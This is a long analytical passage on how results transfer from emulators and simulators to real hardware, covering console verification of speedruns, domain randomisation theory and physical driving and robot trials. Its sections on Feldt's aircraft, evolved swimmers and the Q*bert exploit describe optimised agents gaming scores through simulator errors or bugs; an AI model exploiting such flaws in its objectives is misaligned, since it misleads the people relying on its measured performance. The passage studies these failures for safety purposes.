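Running the same replay several times helps separate random causes from errors in the emulator. When Alyosha replayed *Battletoads in Battlemaniacs* on an SNES, the run always passed the first level, passed the second about half the time and then failed at random, which suggests variation in the hardware. In all three attempts at *The Lost Levels*, the same fish hit Luigi in the same level, which suggests that the emulator implements a rule incorrectly.

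A run of *Batman* for the NES failed at the same point every time it was played on a real console. Alyosha had hoped to fix it by rewriting his emulator. He replaced the main loop and most of the processor code, and the new version passed nearly all the tests in the AccuracyCoin suite. But the input dump for *Batman* changed only near the end, well after the point of failure.

The cartridge might also have caused the failure. It contains a chip called the MMC3, which can interrupt the processor, and different versions of the chip time their interrupts differently. Alyosha discovered that the chip in his earlier tests was an older version than he had thought, which made those tests invalid. He repeated the replay with a newer version, and the replay failed in the same place.

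He then reworked the video chip emulation again, and the emulator passed the entire AccuracyCoin suite as it then stood. *Batman* still failed at the same point. By then Alyosha thought he needed an oscilloscope to watch the console's signals directly, and he didn't own one.

The inputs failed on the console because Alyosha's emulator got one rule about interrupts wrong. An *interrupt* is a signal that makes the processor leave its current program and run another routine, for instance at the end of each frame. The processor checks for interrupts only at certain moments. When it takes a branch, meaning a jump to another part of the program, it checks during the second clock cycle of that instruction. Other hardware can pause the processor at that moment, which lengthens the cycle. The emulator accepted an interrupt that arrived at any time during the lengthened cycle, but the console accepts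 one only at the start.

This small correction fixed *Batman*, a modified version of *Batman*, and *Super Sheffy Bros. 3*, which had also kept failing throughout the rewrite. But *Super Sheffy Bros. 3* worked only if Alyosha applied the new rule to just one of the NES's two kinds of interrupt. When he applied it to both, the run failed in a different way, so he concluded that he did not yet know all the details.

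The test suite had evidently never covered this combination of a branch, a pause and an interrupt. A ten-minute NES run lasts about a billion processor cycles, and a single unusual coincidence among them can change the rest of the run. Passing the tests gave more reason to trust the emulator in general, but did not guarantee that it would match the console throughout this run. Alyosha had noted in the log of failures that failed runs tend to expose hardware behaviour that test programs miss.

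The same thing happened again in 2026, Alyosha reports in *Posts for Alyosha*. A later version of the emulator passed 140 of the 141 tests in a larger suite, but a run of *Astyanax* still failed on the console. The game keeps generating random numbers while it waits for the next frame, so a timing error of one cycle can change what happens next. The run worked after Alyosha added to the emulator a known fault of the MMC3 chip that occasionally makes it miss an interrupt.

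### *Low G Man* and a plausible wrong answer

Replays of *Low G Man* seemed to need more polls on a real NES than in the emulator. Alyosha tried the run in TriCNES, an emulator by 100thCoin that lets the user choose the clock alignment at power-on. The run worked with some alignments and failed with others exactly as it had on his console. He concluded that there were no extra polls and that his console always started in a bad alignment. The run also failed the same way after each of many resets, which is consistent with his conclusion, though an explanation can reproduce a failure exactly and still be incomplete.

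He looked further and found that the extra polls were real. *Low G Man* polls the controller in a routine started by an interrupt that comes once a frame. The game also repeatedly reads a status register in the video chip, and a read at the wrong moment cancels that interrupt. On the console, an interrupt that the emulator had cancelled went through and caused an extra poll.

The timing of those register reads can vary because *Low G Man* also reads from cartridge memory that it has disabled and that its cartridge doesn't contain. As in *Speedy Gonzales*, the processor reads a value left on the bus, and electrical noise sometimes changes that value. The game takes one of two code paths depending on the value, so the noise can shift the later register reads and let the extra interrupt through.

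Alyosha thinks this will probably prevent anyone from ever verifying the game. The failure looked the same after every reset even though noise was part of its cause, so a replay that fails the same way each time may still be failing partly because of noise.

### Which runs count as verified

Around 2023, Bigbass counted more than 200 verified runs among 696 current NES publications on TASVideos. In early 2024, Alyosha wrote that runs made on his emulator, NESHawk, had come to succeed far more often than they failed.

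Neither statement gives the chance that a new run will work. People chose which runs to try, and Bigbass and Alyosha both note that short hobbyist games had raised the count. Many older runs came from inaccurate emulators, and someone had to remake them first. When a run failed, Alyosha often corrected the emulator until that run worked, so its later success is not independent evidence that the emulator is accurate. Alyosha also says that the rewritten version only needs to replicate his own NES.

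Hobbyists also disagree about what "verified" means. In *Clarification on Console Verification flag requirements*, EZGames69 describes a run of *Super Mario Advance 4* that worked on the console after editors added 10 frames at loading screens and removed about 500 frames in which the game creates its save data, because the time this takes varies. EZGames69 argued that the run should count, since the inputs during play had not changed. Alyosha replied that even one added frame means the original movie has failed, and that the right response is to fix the emulator.

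The disagreement is about which claim people want to carry over from the emulator to the console. The edited run supports the claim that the game allows these moves, but the edits are evidence against the claim that the emulator predicts the console. TiKevin83, who had worked on the same run, pointed out that banning added frames would mean re-examining most of the verified NES, SNES and N64 runs, and was not sure that anyone had recorded such edits consistently.

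### Randomising the emulator's starting memory

An emulator that always starts with the same values in memory hides a run's dependence on those values, because the run gives the same result every time. Version 2.3.0 of the NES emulator FCEUX added an option to fill memory with new random values whenever it loads a game. Bigbass used this option to replay existing runs, and some that had always worked in the emulator began to fail at random. In *Mickey Mousecapade*, for example, enemies appeared in different places. Until then, people could detect this dependence only by replaying a run repeatedly on the console and guessing.

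Replaying a run in an emulator from many random memory states tests whether it depends on what memory holds at the start. This requires neither a console nor knowledge of what real memory contains. Nobody can try every possible content, but many successful random starts support the kind of statistical bound that Akella and colleagues use, for starts drawn in the same way. Real memory is not uniformly random, as *Time Lord* and its all-zero start suggest, so a run can fail the test and still work on most consoles.

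Turning off randomness can make an emulator behave less like a real console. With the SNES emulator bsnes set to no randomness, *Super Mario Kart* started with the two-player option selected. On Alyosha's console, the game always started with the one-player option selected, and the emulator's "low entropy" setting reproduced this.

The same method works for other unknowns. TriCNES lets a user try each clock alignment, and Alyosha discovered the sensitivity of *Super Metroid* by varying the audio rate in the emulator. But randomisation covers only the quantities someone thought to vary. It would not have exposed the wrong interrupt rule behind the *Batman* failure, because the emulator applied that rule from every starting state.

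### Players that can react

One might object that these failures are weak evidence about robots or other agents, because a fixed list of inputs is unusually fragile. The list can't adjust if it falls a frame late, so the remaining button presses no longer match the situation in the game. The SNES survey supports this objection, because the variation in the audio clock that can ruin a TAS has little effect on a human's time. Cecil told 404 Media that even the fastest consoles would save a human speedrunner less than a second over a whole run.

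A little feedback would fix some runs. In *Mega Man X*, random audio timing means that each time a text box closes, the next action can fall anywhere within about three frames. Alyosha could match the first of these events in the emulator but not all the later ones. He proposed a device that monitors the video signal and waits for a chosen pixel to change colour before it continues. In 2026 he was building one, and had listed *F-Zero* and *Aladdin* among the runs it might fix.

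So agents that observe and correct should fail less often on a console than fixed lists of inputs do. They still face the same differences between emulator and console, and feedback helps with only some of them.

An agent can correct an error only if it observes the error in time to act. Alyosha expects his device to help where a run only has to wait for the right moment, but not where the emulator and the console must agree to the exact cycle. In *Super Star Wars*, the random numbers depend closely on the audio rate, so waiting for a pixel can't restore the sequence that the run was built around. A player who can respond to different enemies might still win, but a guarantee for that player would have to cover every sequence the console can produce, and a test from a single starting state covers only one of them.

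Some failures can't be fixed by changing the inputs. A run of *Kaizo Mario World 3*, a fan-made version of *Super Mario World*, entered the final level normally in the emulator, but the game crashed there on the console. When Alyosha loaded a saved game and walked to the level by hand, the game crashed again.

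## Why optimised policies seek out a simulator's mistakes

Training a policy in a simulator is a search, often with millions of attempts, that keeps whatever scores well. A policy can score well either because it is good or because errors in the simulator inflate its score. Similarly, someone using an emulator to find inputs for a tool-assisted speedrun also keeps those that work only because the emulator is wrong. Simulator errors are therefore more dangerous for a policy chosen in the simulator than for one that came from elsewhere.

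### Choosing among noisy scores

Suppose two policies both have a real score of 50, and the simulator's score for each is independently and equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. For either policy alone, the simulator is right on average. But an engineer who runs both and picks the higher score will see 60 in three cases out of four and 40 in the fourth, an average of 55. With ten such policies, the best simulated score is almost always 60, but the chosen policy's real score is still 50.

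Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the *simulation optimisation bias*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \ge 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's settings and $\xi$ for uncertain physical quantities such as masses and friction. $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's expected score for a given $\xi$, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is its average score over $n$ random draws of $\xi$. In the two-policy example, the bias is 55 − 50 = 5. The bias can't be negative, because the highest score on any sample is at least the truly best policy's score on that sample, and that policy's score is right on average.

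Rare but large errors are a greater threat to safety. In the example of the car and the obstacle, suppose one careful policy stops 1 m short, both in the simulator and in reality. All the other policies are reckless and hit the obstacle in reality, but each has a 1% chance of appearing to stop 2 m short because of a simulator error. The engineer keeps the policy with the largest simulated margin.

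| Reckless policies tried | Chance that the engineer keeps one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The simulator is right about 99% of the reckless policies, but after the engineer has tried 500 of them, it is almost certainly wrong about the one the engineer keeps. The table assumes that the errors are independent and that the engineer tries policies at random. Training moves towards higher scores, so it can reach a rare error sooner than random trials would.

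Selection also undermines the statistical bound from 299 safe runs, which assumes that the policy was chosen before the runs. A policy that crashes in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing all 299, so about five in every hundred such policies will pass by luck. Testing the chosen policy again on new runs corrects for this luck. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) gives the same advice about reporting an agent's best score in Atari games. New runs don't correct for an error that the simulator makes every time.

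### Feldt's aircraft

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary program to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the story in its collection of first-hand accounts. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the braking pressure on the drums. An evolutionary program tests many candidates, keeps those with the best scores, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process.

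Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, and they braked even heavy bombers efficiently. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he began to suspect the physics simulator. When the simulated force on the hook became too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot, so a controller that braked with enormous force could get a perfect score.

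This error was permissive, and it affected only forces that no sensible engineer would design for, so ordinary tests could easily have missed it. A proof would not have caught it either, because if a controller's force always rolls over to zero, the statement "the force on the pilot never exceeds the limit" is true in the simulator.

Lehman and colleagues describe several similar cases. Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers that reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The simulator calculated motion approximately, and its errors added energy when parts moved quickly. In another simulator, creatures made of fewer cells got longer time steps. Evolution produced creatures of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps and moved along using the force that pushed them back out.

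Fixing such errors one at a time may not be enough. William Punch worked with physicists on a program that searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next results broke a different physical law.

These stories show that search can find simulator errors, but not how often it does, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions based on how interesting the anecdotes were.

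Searching on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors but can still produce a policy that depends on accidental details. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip.

### The *Q\*bert* exploit

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolutionary method to train neural networks on Atari 2600 games. In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. One network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly 1 million before the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best was around 24,000.

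Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network 30 times, with a random wait of up to 30 steps at the start of each run. It scored low in 22 runs. The mean score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050, so the mean is far from the scores in both the 22 low runs and the other eight.

They called the cause an in-game bug but could not explain it. Some Atari players suspected the emulator instead. In the forum thread *qbert infinite points* (mckafka99, 2018), one player tried to repeat the trick and failed. A few weeks later another, gsampson35, reported doing it on a real console by following the network's moves and then pausing for a split second when the level ended. According to Atari Compendium, a catalogue of tricks and bugs, repeating the moves without the right pause also produces the glitched pyramid, both on a real console and in the emulator Stella, but an enemy called Coily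 then appears and the next round soon begins as normal.

The Compendium credits a Glen Sampson, who is probably gsampson35, so the two reports are not independent. But it also credits other people, and two forum members remembered seeing the glitch on their own consoles years earlier.

In another thread, *ai beats qbert in all new way* (LS650, 2018), a user called ChildOfCv suggested a possible cause that would also lie in the game's code. ChildOfCv noted that the countdown that ends a level is stored in memory directly after a list of the enemies' horizontal positions. If Coily moves one row too far down, the game may keep writing his position over the countdown, which then never reaches zero. ChildOfCv had not tested this and called it just a theory.

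The bug is therefore very probably in the game. If so, the emulator reproduced it correctly, and the second premise of the argument, that the simulator matches the real system, still holds. The mistake was to use the score as a measure of good play. In Feldt's case, low stress was a reasonable thing to reward, but the simulator calculated it wrongly. A more accurate simulator would have removed Feldt's perfect scores but left the *Q\*bert* exploit in place. An engineer can't tell from the scores alone which kind of case it is, so someone has to try the policy on the real system.

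### Memorised games and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test bed for game-playing agents, runs Atari games in the Stella emulator. In its original form, almost every game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore ignore the screen and memorise a list of actions, as a tool-assisted speedrun does.

Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent called the Brute, which records every sequence of actions and observations in a branching tree. Because nothing in the games is random, the agent needs to try a branch only once to learn exactly where it leads. It follows the best sequence so far and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

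They introduced *sticky actions* to prevent memorisation. At each step, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised list with 20 changes of action then has only a 0.3% chance of running unaltered, while an agent that watches the screen can adjust. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen.

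| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute had the highest scores in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, so anyone choosing by score would have chosen a memorised list.

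A random wait at the start, as in the *Q\*bert* runs, is a weaker remedy because the game is still deterministic afterwards. Machado and colleagues report that agents like the Brute still do well. In *Freeway*, the wait has no effect.

*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training such agents, turns sticky actions on by default. They usually lower scores, but in its tests the better of two learning methods still outscored the other.

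Sticky actions test whether a policy depends on exact timing. They don't imitate a real fault of the console, and they do little against a bug that is easy to trigger. For example, another of the *Q\*bert* solutions that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found was to repeatedly lure Coily into jumping off the pyramid for points. A forum member who knew a version of this trick said it works every time.

Sticky actions are more useful in a proof than in a test. A run in which no action sticks is always possible, so a proof that a policy can never reach a forbidden state with sticky actions also holds for the emulator without them, whereas a good average score with sticky actions doesn't guarantee a good score without them.

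### Noise and transferability

Robotics researchers met the same problem in the 1990s. Nick Jakobi proposed simulators that model only what the task needs and add noise to the rest. Muratore and colleagues say such noise is meant to keep the learner from focusing on small details that may not exist on the robot. Noise can hide a small error in a sensor reading, but it can't add a behaviour the simulator lacks. The noise is also part of the simulator, so a policy may come to depend on it.

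Koos, Mouret and Doncieux took a different approach, which they called transferability. They tried a few policies on the real robot and measured how far its behaviour differed from the simulation. From these trials they built a model that predicts the difference for untried policies, then searched for policies with a high simulated score and a small predicted difference. This steers the search away from the parts of the simulator that are probably wrong. But the model is based on a few trials and has errors too, and the search will favour policies whose difference the model underestimates.

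### What domain randomisation guarantees

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator by drawing new values for quantities such as mass, friction or delay before each training run. The program searches for the policy with the best average score over all the draws. A policy that works at only one value of friction will do badly in most runs.

Muratore and colleagues prove that their estimate of how far a policy falls short of the best one shrinks or stays the same, on average, as the number of sampled simulators increases. Their algorithm stops training when the estimated shortfall is small enough. The resulting policies worked on real equipment without further training, balancing a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart. But the theory does not cover an error that all the sampled simulators share, because it assumes the real system is one more draw from the distribution the simulators are sampled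 from.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, work out when the method provably succeeds. They compare the total reward of the trained policy on the real system with that of the best possible policy for that system. For a set of $M$ simulators and a horizon of $H$ steps, the difference is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

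The total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero in long runs. The result has several conditions:

- One of the simulators must match the real system exactly.
- The policy needs a memory, so that it can work out from experience which system it is in.
- From any state, some policy must be able to reach any other state within $D$ steps on average.

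If the set of simulators is infinite, as when friction can take any value in a range, two conditions replace exact sampling. The probability of sampling a simulator close to the real system must be positive, and the policy must score similarly on such simulators.

The third condition is the hardest to meet in safety work, because it means that no mistake is permanent. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample that lacks this condition, in which an agent chooses one of $M$ actions at the start. One action leads to a state that gives a reward at every step, the others lead to states that give none, and the agent can never leave the state it reaches. The right action is different in each simulator, and the agent can't find out which simulator applies before it chooses. With ten actions, it chooses wrongly nine times out of ten and then gets no reward, even though the real system is in the set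 of simulators. A crash is also a permanent mistake, so a policy fails if it must crash once to learn how its brakes behave.

The policy with the best average score can be unsafe even without an unlucky first choice. The car at 10 m/s with 8 m to spare must brake at 6.25 m/s² or more to stop in time. Suppose an engineer trains it in a simulator that draws the braking strength evenly from 6 to 9 m/s². Driving at full speed earns 1 point if the car stops in time and loses 5 if it crashes, while a slow approach always earns 0. At full speed the car crashes in one draw out of twelve, so it earns 0.5 points on average, and training will select full speed. If the real brakes give 6.1 m/s², the car will crash even though that value is within the range used in training.

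Randomising the simulator's parameters does not guarantee safety by itself. Safety is guaranteed only if the real system lies within the randomised range and the policy is safe for every system in that range, not just good on average. If the real brakes give a deceleration of 5.9 m/s² and that is outside the range, even a proof for the whole range does not cover them.

The range is also hard to choose, because a wide range is more likely to include the real system but may leave no policy that works everywhere in it. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) finds that the choice strongly affects how well a policy performs in the real environment, and adjusts the range by testing trained policies there. Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, point out that domain randomization usually requires a target close to the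 training conditions. They train a family of policies and search for the best one on the target system, which copes with larger model errors in five simulated tasks. Both approaches need trials on the target, and where a single crash is unacceptable, those trials need their own safety argument.

Randomisation also leaves wrong rules in place, such as the interrupt rule behind the *Batman* failure. Randomising the aircraft's weight and speed would not have stopped the force in Feldt's simulator from overflowing to zero.

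### Correcting the simulator where policies exploit it

Instead of making the policy tolerate errors, one can train the simulator to have fewer errors that a policy could exploit. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that people usually fit a learned simulator to minimise its average prediction error. Such a simulator can be right almost everywhere and still be wrong at one step that a policy can learn to repeat. They propose to minimise the worst error in any policy's score:

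$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \right|$$

Here $M$ is the real system, $\hat{M}$ is the simulator, and $V_\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less. The formula describes a game in which one player looks for the policy whose simulated score is most wrong and the other corrects the simulator.

Dann and colleagues look for policies that the simulator scores wrongly by training an agent on the real system and rewarding it wherever the simulator's predictions are wrong. They prove that the error in any policy's score is at most a constant times the largest total reward this agent could earn. They then train the simulator on the agent's experience and repeat the process.

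In five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions where small differences have large effects, such as ground contact and joint limits. On a pendulum, the error in these sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. An engineer comparing average errors would therefore have chosen the simulator that was less accurate in the sensitive regions.

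Dann and colleagues also trained policies entirely inside the learned simulators and then tested them in the "real" environment. Policies trained in simulators fitted with their method came close to the best possible score in all four tasks, while those trained in simulators fitted in the usual way failed in three. The "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, MuJoCo, so these results are not evidence about physical machines.

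The guarantee multiplies the measured error by a factor $\kappa$, which must be at least the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time in situations that make up 0.1% of the data, $\kappa$ must be at least 100. If the data leave out a situation that some policy can reach, the guarantee is void.

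A bound on reward can also serve as a bound on safety if the only reward is 1 point for a crash, because the expected total is then a discounted probability of crashing. But the version of the theorem for continuous states assumes that a policy's expected future reward changes gradually with the state. This assumption may fail near an obstacle, where a few centimetres can separate a safe stop from a collision. The method also sends an agent to the places where the simulator's predictions are worst, and a physical robot may break in some of those places.

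## How often results carry over in physical trials

Several teams have run the same tests in a simulator and on a physical machine. Most report how closely the average scores agree, but a safety guarantee depends on individual cases, especially those that are safe in the simulator and unsafe on the machine.

### Why a high correlation can hide missed failures

Suppose three robot policies fail in 10, 20 and 30 of 100 test cases on the real robot. In the simulator they fail equally often, but in different cases. The results for the first policy are:

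| | Unsafe on the robot | Safe on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in the simulator | 0 | 10 |
| Safe in the simulator | 10 | 80 |

The simulator predicts the success rates of all three policies exactly, so the correlation between simulated and real scores is 1, but the simulator reveals none of the real failures.

The *false-safe rate* is the share of cases that were safe in the simulator but are unsafe on the real system, here 10 of 90, or 11%. It matters to someone deciding whether to trust a pass. Someone using the simulator to look for dangers is more concerned with the *miss rate*, the share of real failures that looked safe in the simulator, here 10 of 10.

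The opposite error, a false alarm, wastes engineers' time but injures nobody. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, therefore argue that a measure of simulator quality should treat the two errors differently. Few studies report enough to do so. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported measurements for more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only one can't show whether an error in, say, the camera images changes the result of a safety test.

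### A car and a hesitating pedestrian

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of simulated tests with trials of a full-sized car. The software tested is long out of date, but the paper lists every run, so readers can count the tests that were safe in simulation but unsafe with the real car.

The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ Hybrid with laser, camera and GPS sensors. It ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. The simulator, LGSVL, ran Apollo in a detailed digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The tests varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A test counted as unsafe if the centres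 of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre.

A search program tried 1,294 combinations in the simulator, and 2% were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues used plots of the results to pick seven combinations to repeat on the track, with a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform. Two had been unsafe in the simulator, and two had been safe with only safe combinations around them. The other three were marginal: safe, but close to unsafe combinations.

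| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5 |
| Marginal (3 tests) | 10 | 1 |
| Safe (2 tests) | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it.

The single false-safe result was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, measured between centres. The closest distance in the simulator was 5.85 m, the second-largest of the seven tests and larger than in one of the two "safe" ones. An engineer who judged the tests by simulated distance alone would have considered this one of the safest. The sign of danger was that similar combinations had failed.

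Repeating a test on the track often gave a very different result. In five runs of one marginal test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. One run of a "safe" test cleared the 2.5 m limit by 0.29 m, compared with a simulated margin of 2.95 m.

Fremont and colleagues suggest several causes for the differences. The car may have started from a slightly different place because of GPS error. The simulator may have modelled the car's motion or its sensor data imprecisely. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator, which can change its timing. The dummy's timing was imprecise too, because a person had to start it when a countdown ended.

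Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the dummy's recorded movements to separate the simulator's errors from errors in setting up the tests. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. They measured the worst deviation between two paths, counting both distance and timing. It averaged 5 to 11 metres or seconds between track and simulator, compared with about 1 to 4 among repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to find useful tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

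They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before impact.

The study had too few runs to estimate the false-safe rate reliably. Even if 45% of runs of the "safe" tests were unsafe, five safe runs in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. More runs would have taken a lot of staff time, since setup took eight people half a day and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes.

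The choice of tests also makes the simulator look better at finding failures than it may be. The simulator missed only one of the six unsafe runs on the track, but tests it rated unsafe made up about a third of the track runs and only 2% of the simulated combinations. If the track results held for all 1,294 combinations, about 1.3% would be unsafe both in the simulator and on the track (5/8 of 2%), and about 6.5% would be false-safe (1/15 of 98%), so the simulator would miss about five real failures in six. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the fifteen simulator-safe runs came from marginal tests, which are riskier than typical safe ones. Still, when nearly every case passes in the simulator, even a low false-safe rate can mean that it misses most real failures.

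### A small car in simulation and in two rooms

A more recent experiment found larger disagreements. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, and a digital copy of it. They tested two driving systems. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed. The other uses separate modules to locate obstacles with the depth sensor, plan a path and follow it. Both had to stay in their lane and avoid obstacles on an easy course, a harder one with obstacles at and just after a turn, and a track in a room the camera network had not seen in training.

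They also tried *mixed reality*, in which the physical car drives on the physical track while a program inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Driving system and course | Real car | Simulator | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
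| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All runs | 7 of 29 | 5 of 29 | 7 of 29 |

The real car and the simulated car failed a similar number of times, 7 and 5. But all five simulated failures were false alarms, and the simulator missed both situations in which the real car failed.

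Perception errors caused the modular system's failures. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both on the real car and in the simulator. With its own sensor, the real car failed half the time, while the simulated sensor's data was too clean to cause failures.

The simulator's errors in the car's motion were also large, but they mattered less here. Given the same steering commands as the real car, the simulated car turned left in a circle whose radius was 45% too small. The planner observes the car's position and corrects its path, which probably compensated for much of this error. The planner could not correct for an obstacle that the sensor had misplaced.

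Mixed reality matched the real car's failure count in every row, presumably because it uses the real camera, depth sensor and motors. The result is encouraging but rests on six situations and one small car. Mixed reality also requires a physical vehicle, so it can't produce thousands of runs overnight.

The policy on a real vehicle can also differ slightly from the one tested in simulation. A participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, pointed out that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress and convert it for the vehicle's computer. The result may then fail to carry over even if the simulator is accurate.

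### Two robots built to the same design

Even a perfect model of one machine may not fit another from the same production line. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of difference with a robot that plays Atari games. A camera films the screen, a computer chooses an action, and three motors move the joystick and press the button of an ordinary Atari controller.

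The system takes about 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames of the game, to respond to a change on the screen, which is roughly as long as a person takes. This does not include the time a neural network needs to choose an action. Most simulated versions of these games pause until the agent acts.

Javed and colleagues first showed that a policy could learn directly on the robot. They trained it on six games, including *Pong* and *Seaquest*, in runs of five and a half hours. The runs took about 145 hours in total and needed no human intervention. They then trained policies for six hours on one robot and tested each policy on that robot and on a second robot and controller of the same design. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games. In *Pong*, the policy moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it.

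The games ran in an emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment, on a small computer. The study compares two robots playing these games, so it does not measure how well a policy trained in a simulator would do on a robot. It also measures scores, which are only indirectly related to safety.

It does show a limit on what a more accurate simulator can achieve. If two robots of the same design differ enough to spoil a policy, a simulator that exactly reproduces the first will be wrong about the second. A guarantee for a whole product line therefore has to cover the variation between units. In two games, Javed and colleagues let the policy continue learning on the second robot, and its score recovered somewhat, but results from earlier tests may not hold for the changed policy.

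### Predicting a robot's success with video models

General-purpose robots can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all physically. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that conventional physics simulators also have trouble with some of these tasks, such as those involving soft objects or a lot of contact. Many researchers have therefore turned to *world models*, neural networks that generate video of what a robot's cameras would see after each action. The robot's policy acts on the generated images as if they were real.

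World models can predict average success rates well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies, each in the same 90 test sessions. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983. However, the test was open loop because the world model received actions the policy had already chosen. It did not show whether the policy would have chosen the same actions while watching the generated video.

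In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo to a two-armed robot. They checked its predictions of closed-loop behaviour against more than 1,600 physical trials with eight versions of a policy. The adapted model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most. New objects to handle hurt more than a new background, which hurt more than extra clutter. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86.

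They also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot reached for a block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot did the same. This confirms that some simulated dangers are real, but measuring the false-safe rate would require physical trials of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

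Other world models err on the dangerous side. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks but slightly higher scores in the world model than on the robot. One reason for such errors is that world models can invent successes. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which uses a physics simulator as its reference, existing world models showed objects being picked up when the gripper had actually missed them. The fitted line between true success $x$ and predicted success $y$ was

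$$y = 0.919x + 0.087.$$

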